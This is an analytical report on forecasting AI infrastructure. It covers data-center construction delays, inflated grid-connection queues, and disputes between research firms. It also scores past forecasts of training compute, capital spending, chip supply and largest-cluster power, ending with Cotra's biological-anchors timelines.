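Bad weather, late deliveries and a lack of electricians can all delay construction. Core Scientific, which was building data centers for CoreWeave, planned to deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025. Satellite images from late October showed that several of its buildings in Denton, Texas, still had no cooling machines on them.

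Even the opening date can be ambiguous, because large sites open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would start in March 2026 and the whole site would be running in September 2027. Counting the whole site as 2026 capacity would have been wrong even if Microsoft met those dates. Some sites also have performance problems after the power comes on, as Stargate's Abilene site and xAI's first Colossus both did, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

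The stages overlap, since experienced companies order transformers long before the walls go up. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of land, a definite source of power, and permits. It can take more than four years to buy land and finish a data center on it, but a developer who buys land in 2027 could still open by the end of 2031, so a five-year forecast has to include projects that do not exist yet.

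### Two late projects

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe two delays in detail. One lasted months and the other will probably last years.

In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 25 MW in New Jersey by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, and it planned to save time with prefabricated parts. The outer building went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer to install than DataOne expected. About 25 MW was running by mid-December. The site reached 50 MW, its September target, in January or February 2026. That was 10 or 11 months after the announcement, which is still very fast for the industry.

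In a year-end count, 75% of this project's capacity would be late, although another 25 MW arrived within about two months. Any statistic on delays that uses a cutoff date has this problem, because a six-week delay counts the same as a three-year one.

The second case is Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The plan was to power it with on-site gas turbines. The applicant split the power plant in two and asked for a separate air permit for each half, promising to keep each just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one half could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

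In April 2026 Oracle gave up on the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit much less. But fuel cells also need gas, and all of it had to come through one new pipeline due in August 2026. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, after the project missed a deadline for a historic-preservation approval, the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route.

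Oracle said in June that it would deliver OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the site to get its first power in 2029. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents there in the fourth quarter of 2028, which is about a quarter as much compute as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A forecaster who gets this one site wrong will have a visible error in the total for 2028.

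It is hard to tell whether Stargate as a whole is on schedule, because the program does not share its timelines (Latitude Media, 2026). OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion program in January 2025 (ServerNews, *Stargate*, 2026). In November 2026 the Abilene site had 824 MW of IT power, about 8% of the program's 10 GW target. A Wisconsin site due in the second half of 2027 may be late because regulators have not yet approved its grid connection (ServerNews, *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*, 2026).

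Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is doing better. It received a permit for a 2.6 GW gas plant in November 2026, after the state stopped issuing such permits for two months, according to the Cleanview newsletter (Thomas, 2026). Construction was well under way by then, although an earlier permit covered less than half of the power the campus needs. In New Mexico, Wisconsin and Shackelford County, the schedule has depended on permission to connect or generate power.

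### Why queues overstate demand

By April 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads, and data centers accounted for over 87% of that. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the data center requests as phantom demand. The remaining 46 GW or so is still more than five times the 8.5 GW that Goldman Sachs counts as opening in the whole United States in 2025.

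Much of the excess comes from the duplicate requests that Koomey warned about. If a developer approaches five utilities about a single 1 GW data center and all five plan for it, together they will prepare 5 GW of supply. The utilities can't see the duplicates because they don't share these requests with one another, as St. John explains in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That’s a big problem*.

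Other applicants have no customer. Land with a grid connection is worth more than land without one, and some companies sell or lease such land as a business. For example, if an application costs $100,000 and a connection would add $20 million to a site's value, applying is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is above 0.5%. If many landowners make this calculation, the queue will fill with projects that their sponsors think are unlikely to succeed.

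Utilities and states have responded by making applications more expensive or more binding. They charge study fees to pay for the engineers who assess each request, and they require deposits that applicants may lose by withdrawing. They also use take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for most of the power they reserve even if they do not use it.

Texas set fairly mild terms in Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants for a grid connection to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the study and accept power cuts under some conditions. The fee is tiny for a serious developer, since a 1.2 GW project in San Marcos will cost more than $10 billion. Proof of site control probably deters more speculative requests, because it stops people from requesting power for land they do not have. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests slowed after the law.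 But the queue did not shrink, and by mid-2026 it stood at 438 GW, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves much of that state, went further in a settlement it proposed in October 2024. Data centers would commit for 12 years to pay each month for at least 85% of the energy they said they needed. They would also disclose more about their finances and pay an exit fee if they backed out. A developer that reserved 1 GW and used 400 MW would pay for 850 MW. One that signed such contracts with five utilities for a single 1 GW data center would pay for at least 4.25 GW. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility tightened its requirements in 2025.

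Some of the 17 GW that left may have been real projects that developers moved to a utility with easier terms. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which do build data centers, had asked for looser requirements than AEP Ohio proposed. The remaining 13 GW may not all be built either, because developers can still fail to get permits or equipment.

The same gap between requests and commitments exists nationwide. About 600 GW of proposed US data centers had not yet secured power in August 2026, while 183 GW had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026). At the 2025 rate of construction, even the 183 GW would take more than 20 years to build.

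### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate (2026) counted about 140 large data center projects due to open worldwide that year, totaling at least 16 GW. About 5 GW was under construction. Developers had announced the other 11 GW but had not started building it, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. The firm expected 30% to 50% of the total to be late, which would leave 8 to 11 GW on time.

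News outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of US data centers faced delay or cancellation. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, but it may have missed others. Its analyst Olivia Wang said in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline's count missed many sites, since the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They said it also treated speculative projects as real, though no careful forecaster would have expected them in 2026. One company had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for North American data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves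 and by less than 5% for those they rent.

Other data support the first criticism. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Part of the difference arises because Sightline includes only data centers above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) put the capacity under construction worldwide at more than 23 GW in September 2025.

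That 23 GW is not directly comparable with Sightline's 5 GW, because it includes buildings due in 2027 or later. SemiAnalysis's figure for the two hyperscalers may also include such buildings. But if builds take 18 to 24 months and finish at an even pace, 14 to 19 GW of the 23 GW would be complete by the end of 2026. Some of that opened in late 2025, but probably not enough to leave only 5 GW.

SemiAnalysis's stable forecast is weaker evidence. A forecast that hardly changes may be accurate, or its makers may be slow to notice that it is wrong. SemiAnalysis did expect CoreWeave to have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, and CoreWeave passed that level by the third quarter, but CoreWeave had forecast the same number itself.

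The best evidence on outcomes comes from a third firm, SynMax. Its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* checked a September 2025 list of 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time. About 10 GW opened in total, around half of it from projects added to the list later. Few companies can build a large data center in under ten months, so most of those later additions were probably already under construction in September but missing from the list.

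Taking the list at face value would have given a forecast 10% too high. Halving it to account for delays would have given 5.5 GW, almost 50% too low. The face-value forecast was close only because the list included late projects and left out others, and these errors nearly canceled out, which may not happen again. A forecaster who corrects for the late projects therefore also has to correct for the missing ones.

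These results support both sides. About half of the listed capacity missed its date, at the top of the range Sightline gave for 2026. The delays barely reduced total openings, as SemiAnalysis argued. The SynMax test covers only the first half of 2026, so it cannot settle either firm's claims about the full year.

SynMax could also predict some of the delays. It uses satellite images to estimate the earliest date each building could be finished. Twelve projects totaling 2.2 GW were scheduled to open before that date, and all but one 30 MW facility were late.

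All three firms sell data, so they have a commercial interest in warning about delays or calling rivals' data worthless. Sightline's customers include utilities, investors and equipment makers, SemiAnalysis sells to technology companies and investors, and SynMax published its test to promote its tracking service. SemiAnalysis accuses its rivals of letting an AI program collect press releases, but it also uses AI agents to monitor government websites. Sightline says its analysts work alongside its AI system.

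Old counts also keep circulating. In July 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same 5 GW and 11 GW but attributed them to Currence, apparently Sightline's new name. The numbers were five months old by then, long enough for builders to have started or finished many of the projects.

Forecasters disagree more about 2027. An industry list had 37 GW due to open in the United States that year, but as of August 4, 2026, developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so one started in August would finish in early 2028. SynMax therefore expects capacity in the low 20s of gigawatts to open in 2027. Goldman Sachs assumes 36 GW in its estimate of total capacity at the end of that year. If 22 GW opens, Goldman's figure will have been about 1.6 times the actual one,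 despite being forecast only a year and a half ahead.

### Weighting projects by stage

A planner can multiply the capacity at each stage of development by the chance that a project at that stage opens on time, then add up the results. This avoids having to accept or reject a whole list of projects. Some US utilities have begun to do this, according to St. John, and the California Energy Commission uses a version of the method.

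For Sightline's list, suppose that projects under construction have an 85% chance of opening on time and announced projects have a 20% chance. Both odds are illustrative. The expected capacity is then 5 × 0.85 + 11 × 0.20 = 6.45 GW, or about 6.5 GW. The table keeps those odds and changes only the count:

| Assumption | Under construction | Only announced | Expected on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline's count is right | 5 GW | 11 GW | 6.5 GW |
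| Half of the "announced" projects have in fact started | 10.5 GW | 5.5 GW | 10.0 GW |
| The list misses another 5 GW under construction | 10 GW | 11 GW | 10.7 GW |
| The list misses another 10 GW under construction | 15 GW | 11 GW | 15.0 GW |

The count of buildings under construction affects the forecast most. Doubling the odds for announced projects to 40% would add 2.2 GW, about half as much as finding another 5 GW under construction. A planner with a limited budget should therefore buy satellite images before debating those odds.

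The 6.5 GW in the first row is slightly more than the nearly 6 GW that Sightline counted in 2025, and is best read as a forecast of what Sightline will count. It is almost certainly less than the world will build, because Goldman Sachs found more than that in one country a year earlier.

It is also below the 8 to 11 GW that Sightline expected. Assuming an 85% chance of opening for the 5 GW under construction, 34% to 63% of the announced projects would have to open within the year to reach that range. That share is surprisingly high, since those projects had shown no construction and a build takes 12 to 18 months. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) based the range on the previous year's record rather than on the headline figures of 5 GW and 11 GW. In that previous year, 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects quietly postponed their opening dates.

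Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) applies a similar method to more than 350 proposals for data centers above 100 MW. It predicts that developers will build half of them and that half of those will reach their planned power, and concludes that data centers will use 25% of the planned power. That figure assumes the other half of the finished sites use no power. If those sites averaged half of their planned power, the total would be 37.5%.

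The odds are based on past projects, and new ones may do worse. First-time developers now sponsor most new US projects, according to Latitude Media, and BloombergNEF's forecast uses historical build rates that one of its authors said could be "too generous." The number of planned and operating projects also nearly tripled between March and August 2026, according to Construction Dive (2026). Builders cannot triple their output in five months, so the share of announced projects they finish has to fall.

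The method gives an average, and the range around it depends on how much projects tend to succeed or fail together. If Sightline's 140 projects were the same size and independent of one another, the total would fall within about 1 GW of 6.5 GW about 95% of the time. But a shortage of transformers or a rise in interest rates delays many projects at once. If such a shock cut the odds of finishing on time to 60% for projects under construction and 10% for the rest, the estimate would drop to 4.1 GW, well below that range.

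### Local opposition

Local opposition could become a shock of this kind. Rogelberg reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 US projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first quarter of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think such numbers exaggerate the effect on construction. Most of the canceled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement with a utility. The four Indiana counties that banned new data centers had none, and in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers were planning less than 5 MW. Companies also tend to withdraw before a vote they expect to lose and try again where they expect less opposition. The project then counts as canceled, but the capacity opens elsewhere, perhaps a year or two later.

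That argument has weakened since June, because developers may find fewer friendly counties to move to. In July, New York became the first state to enact a statewide moratorium, which gives regulators up to a year to write new rules. In a Gallup poll that Business Report cited in August, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data center near them.

After the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026). Developers would not have built most of that anyway. If Uptime's 25% applies, only about 48 GW of the capacity at risk would otherwise have been built.

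Texas matters most because so many developers have chosen it. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during the campaign that she would pause all data center permits until the state had new safeguards. Data centers there already have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, which a pause might not affect. The pause would mainly delay earlier-stage projects, many of which forecasters are counting on for 2028 and later.

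## Have forecasts of AI chips, spending and training compute been too high or too low?

Forecasts of AI spending and chip supply have mostly been too low since 2023. The best-known trend line for training compute, published in 2018, was more than 100 times too high after five years. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 of the size of the largest data center came close for 2026, but their figures for 2030 differ from each other by more than tenfold.

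### Training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. For most models, the researchers counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. For the rest, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough because compute had grown 300,000-fold from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go.

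OpenAI did not predict how long this growth would last. It wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but that it could continue for several more years if companies had enough economic incentive. The largest training runs at the time used hardware worth less than $10 million, so companies could spend more. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long experiments could keep growing so fast.

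The trend stopped holding almost at once. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant ten doublings. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, when the trend line had reached 1.7 × 10²⁴. By May 2023, five years after OpenAI's post, the line stood at about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run, GPT-4's, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the line was about 130 times too high.

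Extrapolating from the lull would have produced an even worse forecast. A forecaster in 2021 who assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep doubling every three years would have predicted about 10²⁴ FLOP for 2026. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much.

Over longer periods, training compute has grown about half as fast as OpenAI's figure of tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Projecting even a measured rate over five years gives a wide range, because Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year implies that training compute would grow by a factor of 1,000 to 7,800.

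In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that cost would soon end the tenfold annual growth in training compute. They used Google's cloud prices to calculate what a training run on OpenAI's trend line would cost. By May 2023 it would cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027, because compute on the trend line doubles seven times every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

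They also calculated when the world would run out of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI accelerators reached data centers each year, including 28 million from Nvidia, and warned that this figure was probably much too high. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia sold only about 770,000 of its leading AI chips in 2022. The two counts cover different chips, but even a 36-fold error would shift the date by only about a year and a half at a 3.4-month doubling time. A forecaster can therefore show that such a steep trend must end soon without knowing the limit precisely.

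Lohn and Musser were right that tenfold growth could not last. They did not say how fast compute would grow afterward, so their forecast cannot be scored as a ratio. But they underestimated how much companies would soon spend. They described a hypothetical GPT-4 as a future milestone that would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. OpenAI finished training the real GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months after their report, with about half that compute. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as had been spent on the search for the Higgs boson. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although that covered all its models and serving its users.

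The mistake mattered for policy because Lohn and Musser advised governments to invest in researchers' skills rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. A later CSET report, *Summary of Scaling AI*, again suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing.

### Spending

Financial analysts have repeatedly underestimated the hyperscalers' capital spending. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts' consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied annual growth of about 20%. Spending grew by more than 50% each year, so even these one-year forecasts were at most 80% of actual spending. In late 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion for five companies. Quartz projected $600 billion to $700 billion for four of them, excluding Oracle.

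The consensus forecast for 2024 is the easiest to excuse, because the largest hyperscalers' combined spending had hardly grown in 2023 and 20% growth was already an acceleration. It is less clear why analysts expected 20% again after a year in which spending grew by more than 50%.

Even some forecasts that looked extreme were too low. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* estimated world AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI finds that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, about twice the essay's figure for 2026. The essay also cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which Aschenbrenner took to imply more than $700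 billion of total AI spending. Spending seems to have passed that level a year early.

Signed contracts are a better guide to the minimum a company will spend over the next few years than to the total. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and is now almost $40 billion a year. If that growth continued, Anthropic would spend $451.6 billion by about autumn 2028. So either its spending is about to grow much more slowly, or it will sign many more contracts.

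### The largest site

Aschenbrenner also used the growth of training compute to project the power needs of the largest single cluster. His estimates, which he called rough, were 100 MW in 2024, 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030.

The essay's forecast for 2026 was close, but slightly low. By October, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each had about 1 GW of IT power and about 1.2 to 1.3 GW of facility power. Facility power is the better comparison because the essay's figures include cooling.

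The essay's forecast came close partly because two errors canceled out. Its starting point was too low, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's Papillion site in Nebraska already had 237 MW of IT power in August 2024. It also overestimated growth, expecting power to grow tenfold in two years, while the record grew 4.4-fold from August 2024 to October 2026.

The essay's growth rate for compute was about right, however. It assumed that the largest cluster's compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time works out to 3.3-fold. But it also assumed that each H100-equivalent would keep needing 1 kilowatt. Chips became more efficient, so power grew only 2.3-fold a year. The efficiency gains also gave the largest site about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, instead of the expected 1 million. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a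 data center of the scale expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than the essay had estimated.

If the record for IT power keeps doubling every ten months from September 2026, it will reach about 6 GW at the end of 2028 and 33 GW at the end of 2030. Including power for cooling would bring these figures closer to the essay's forecasts of 10 and 100 GW, but they would still fall short. Planned sites suggest slower growth, since the record-setting sites due in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI found that a trend line with a bend fits past and planned records better than a straight one, with power growing 1.5-fold a year after the bend. It considers this weak evidence, because it rests on only six past records and five planned ones.

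*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), from the US policy research organization RAND, was much more cautious than the essay. It projected that if training compute kept growing at its recent rate, training could require up to 1 GW at one site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. A 1 GW site opened in 2026, although no one outside Anthropic can confirm that it uses all that power for a single training run.

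| Largest site | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 10 GW | 100 GW |
| Record keeps doubling every ten months | 6 GW | 33 GW |
| Slower growth of the planned sites continues | 3 GW | 7 GW |
| RAND | 1 GW | 8 GW |

The first and last rows are the published forecasts, and the other two are extrapolations of IT power. RAND's 8 GW for 2030 looks far too low or slightly too high, depending on which extrapolation turns out to be right. The essay's 100 GW looks too high under both. The record at the end of 2030 would be about 79 GW with a doubling time of 8 months and about 14 GW with one of 13 months, the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

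### Revenue

Independent reviewers who graded Aschenbrenner's essay in 2025 and 2026 found investment on or ahead of schedule, but those who looked again in 2026 said AI revenue had clearly fallen short. Aschenbrenner had extrapolated that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. In March 2026, the highest figure reviewers could find for any company was about $60 billion.

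Anthropic has since come closer, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). That is $67 billion a year, and the rate was probably lower at the mid-2026 deadline because revenue was growing. Measured against Anthropic's revenue, the forecast was therefore at least 1.5 times too high. By the end of October, the company's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes.

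The essay was more accurate about how fast revenue would grow than about when it would reach $100 billion a year. It started from reports that OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a year in February 2024 and doubling every six months. Continuing that doubling gives $80 billion to $90 billion at the end of October 2026, almost exactly what Anthropic had. The essay reached $100 billion sooner because it rounded its figure for early 2025 up to $10 billion and rounded its dates down. The match is also partly due to hindsight, because the projection starts from OpenAI's revenue but is compared with Anthropic's.

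### Chip supply

Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. Anyone who extended the latest trend would have forecast too little growth for 2023 and too much for the years after it.

Nvidia's AI chip sales were nearly flat in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that they rose from the equivalent of about 71,000 H100s in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. Extending that growth by a year gives a forecast of 90,000 for the last quarter of 2023. The actual number was about 450,000, five times the forecast and almost six times the sales of a year earlier. A forecaster who then assumed sixfold growth every year would have expected quarterly sales to multiply by 216 in the three years to the end of 2026. At 2.5-fold growth a year, they would multiply by about 16, so that forecast would be about 14 times too high.

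In his essay, Aschenbrenner assumed that total AI investment would only double each year, rather than keep growing at the pace of the surge, while the largest clusters tripled. He expected chip shipments of 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and tens of millions in 2026. Epoch AI's data put the first three quarters of 2024 at about 3.4 million, so the full year was probably near the bottom of his range. His 2026 figure also looks right, since sales this year may reach about 32 million.

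Other forecasts predict that growth will slow for reasons that don't depend on chip sales. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each further increase in compute takes longer to carry out. A developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately, but a very large data center or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

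Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing made up for it, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and after five years the largest run would be about a fifth as large as the trend implies. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once.

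Anthropic and OpenAI have so far grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this could end within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how many chips the world makes. For them to keep growing as fast as before, the whole build-out would then have to accelerate from nearly $1 trillion a year.

In 2025, RAND projected that AI data centers would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, assuming that chip supply would keep growing exponentially. At recent growth rates, the power needed for all AI chips sold would rise from about 56 GW at the end of 2026 to 68 GW in spring 2027 and pass 100 GW by the end of that year. RAND's 2027 figure will therefore be about right if it refers to early 2027, or about a third too low if it refers to the end of the year, unless growth slows or many chips sit unused.

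### How few forecasts have run for five years

OpenAI's trend line is the only forecast in this table that is more than five years old. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Made | Horizon | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, OpenAI's trend line | May 2018 | 2 years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.5 |
| Largest training run, OpenAI's trend line | May 2018 | 5 years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 130 |
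| Growth in training compute, Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Up to 3 years | Less than tenfold a year | About fivefold a year | No number to compare |
| Hyperscaler spending, consensus | Start of 2024 and of 2025 | 1 year | Up 20% | Up more than 50% | Below 0.8 |
| Hyperscaler spending, consensus | Late 2025 | 1 year | $527 billion | $600 to $700 billion (projected) | 0.75 to 0.9 |
| World AI investment, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2 years | $500 billion | Nearly $1 trillion | About 0.5 |
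| Power of largest site, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2 years | 1 GW | 1.2 to 1.3 GW | About 0.8 |
| Compute of largest site, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2 years | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | About 0.7 |
| One company's AI revenue, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2 years | $100 billion a year | Below $67 billion (Anthropic) | Above 1.5 |
| Power of largest site, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | 1.5 years | 0.9 GW | 1.04 GW | About 0.9 |

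OpenAI's trend line is also the one least intended as a forecast. Lohn and Musser's report will not be five years old until January 2027, and the essay not until June 2029. Cotra's 2020 report is old enough to check, but it is mainly about when AI will reach certain abilities.

A single five-year result cannot show how large errors usually are over five years, or whether forecasts are usually too high or too low. The low ratios since 2024 don't show which is more common either, because they largely share one cause. Demand for AI grew faster than almost anyone expected, which raised spending, chip sales and the size of the largest sites together. If demand had collapsed, most of the same forecasts would have been too high.

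A forecast's accuracy over its first two years is also weak evidence about the next three. The essay was nearly right about the power of the largest site in 2026 because its low starting point offset its overly high growth rate. By 2030, the growth rate will matter much more than the starting point.

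## Does a correct forecast of compute give a correct forecast of what AI can do?

So far it has not. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, came close to predicting the compute of the largest training run of 2025, but greatly underestimated how much developers would get out of each unit of compute. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was mostly right about compute for the rest of that year, but scores on a leading coding test rose much more slowly than it predicted.

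### From spending to a date

A forecaster starts with how much money developers will spend on a training run and how much computing a dollar will buy. Multiplying the two gives training compute. Better methods then let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Multiplying training compute by the gain from this algorithmic progress gives effective compute. Finally, the forecaster assumes how much effective compute a certain ability requires. The date follows from a formula:

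years to wait = log(compute required ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

An ability that requires a million times today's effective compute is six years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and almost 13 years away if it grows threefold a year.

Some of these steps are much easier to check than others. Spending and chip prices leave records. Researchers have to estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much compute an old result would take with new methods. Nobody can measure how much compute an ability requires before any AI has it, so the forecaster has to guess or use an estimate from another source.

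### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra borrowed it from biology. The question was when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computing it took to produce one. There are several ways to count this, and Epoch AI lists the six that Cotra used, with the weight each received:

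| Anchor | Compute required with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, up to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Human genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

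The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The short horizon is at most 17 minutes, the medium one at most 12 days and the long one at most 32 years. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are too low.

To estimate when developers could afford this much compute, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every two to three years. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reported in 2022.

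### Where the forecast went wrong

The compute forecast was fairly accurate. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists three corrections that Cotra made in 2022. Newer chips were two to three times more powerful than the one in the original calculation, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and they got about half of the chips' top speed instead of a third. With these corrections, a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. Without them, the figure is roughly 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷, so the original $1 billion run would have used 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. By comparison, OpenAI's trend line was 130 times too high over the same number of years.

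Cotra probably expected too much spending on the largest run and too little computing per dollar, and the two errors seem to have canceled out. At the corrected price, a run of Grok 4's size would cost only about $130 million. Cotra's $1 billion was still a bold forecast in 2020. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament expected $35 million for 2024, and developers had already passed that by 2023.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's growth rates with later measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make compute about 30% more productive each year, but the measured gain was about 200%, a tripling. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243. Even with training compute exactly as forecast, effective compute in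 2025 was therefore about 65 times what Cotra's inputs implied.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. The compute this took fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like image classification but not yet at transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. This adjustment caused the smaller part of the error, since even the unadjusted rate would have given a 13-fold gain over five years, which was 18 times too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

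Cotra acknowledged the weakness in the report, writing that algorithmic progress had received the least research time of its four main components. The announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, also warned that the numbers were still in flux.

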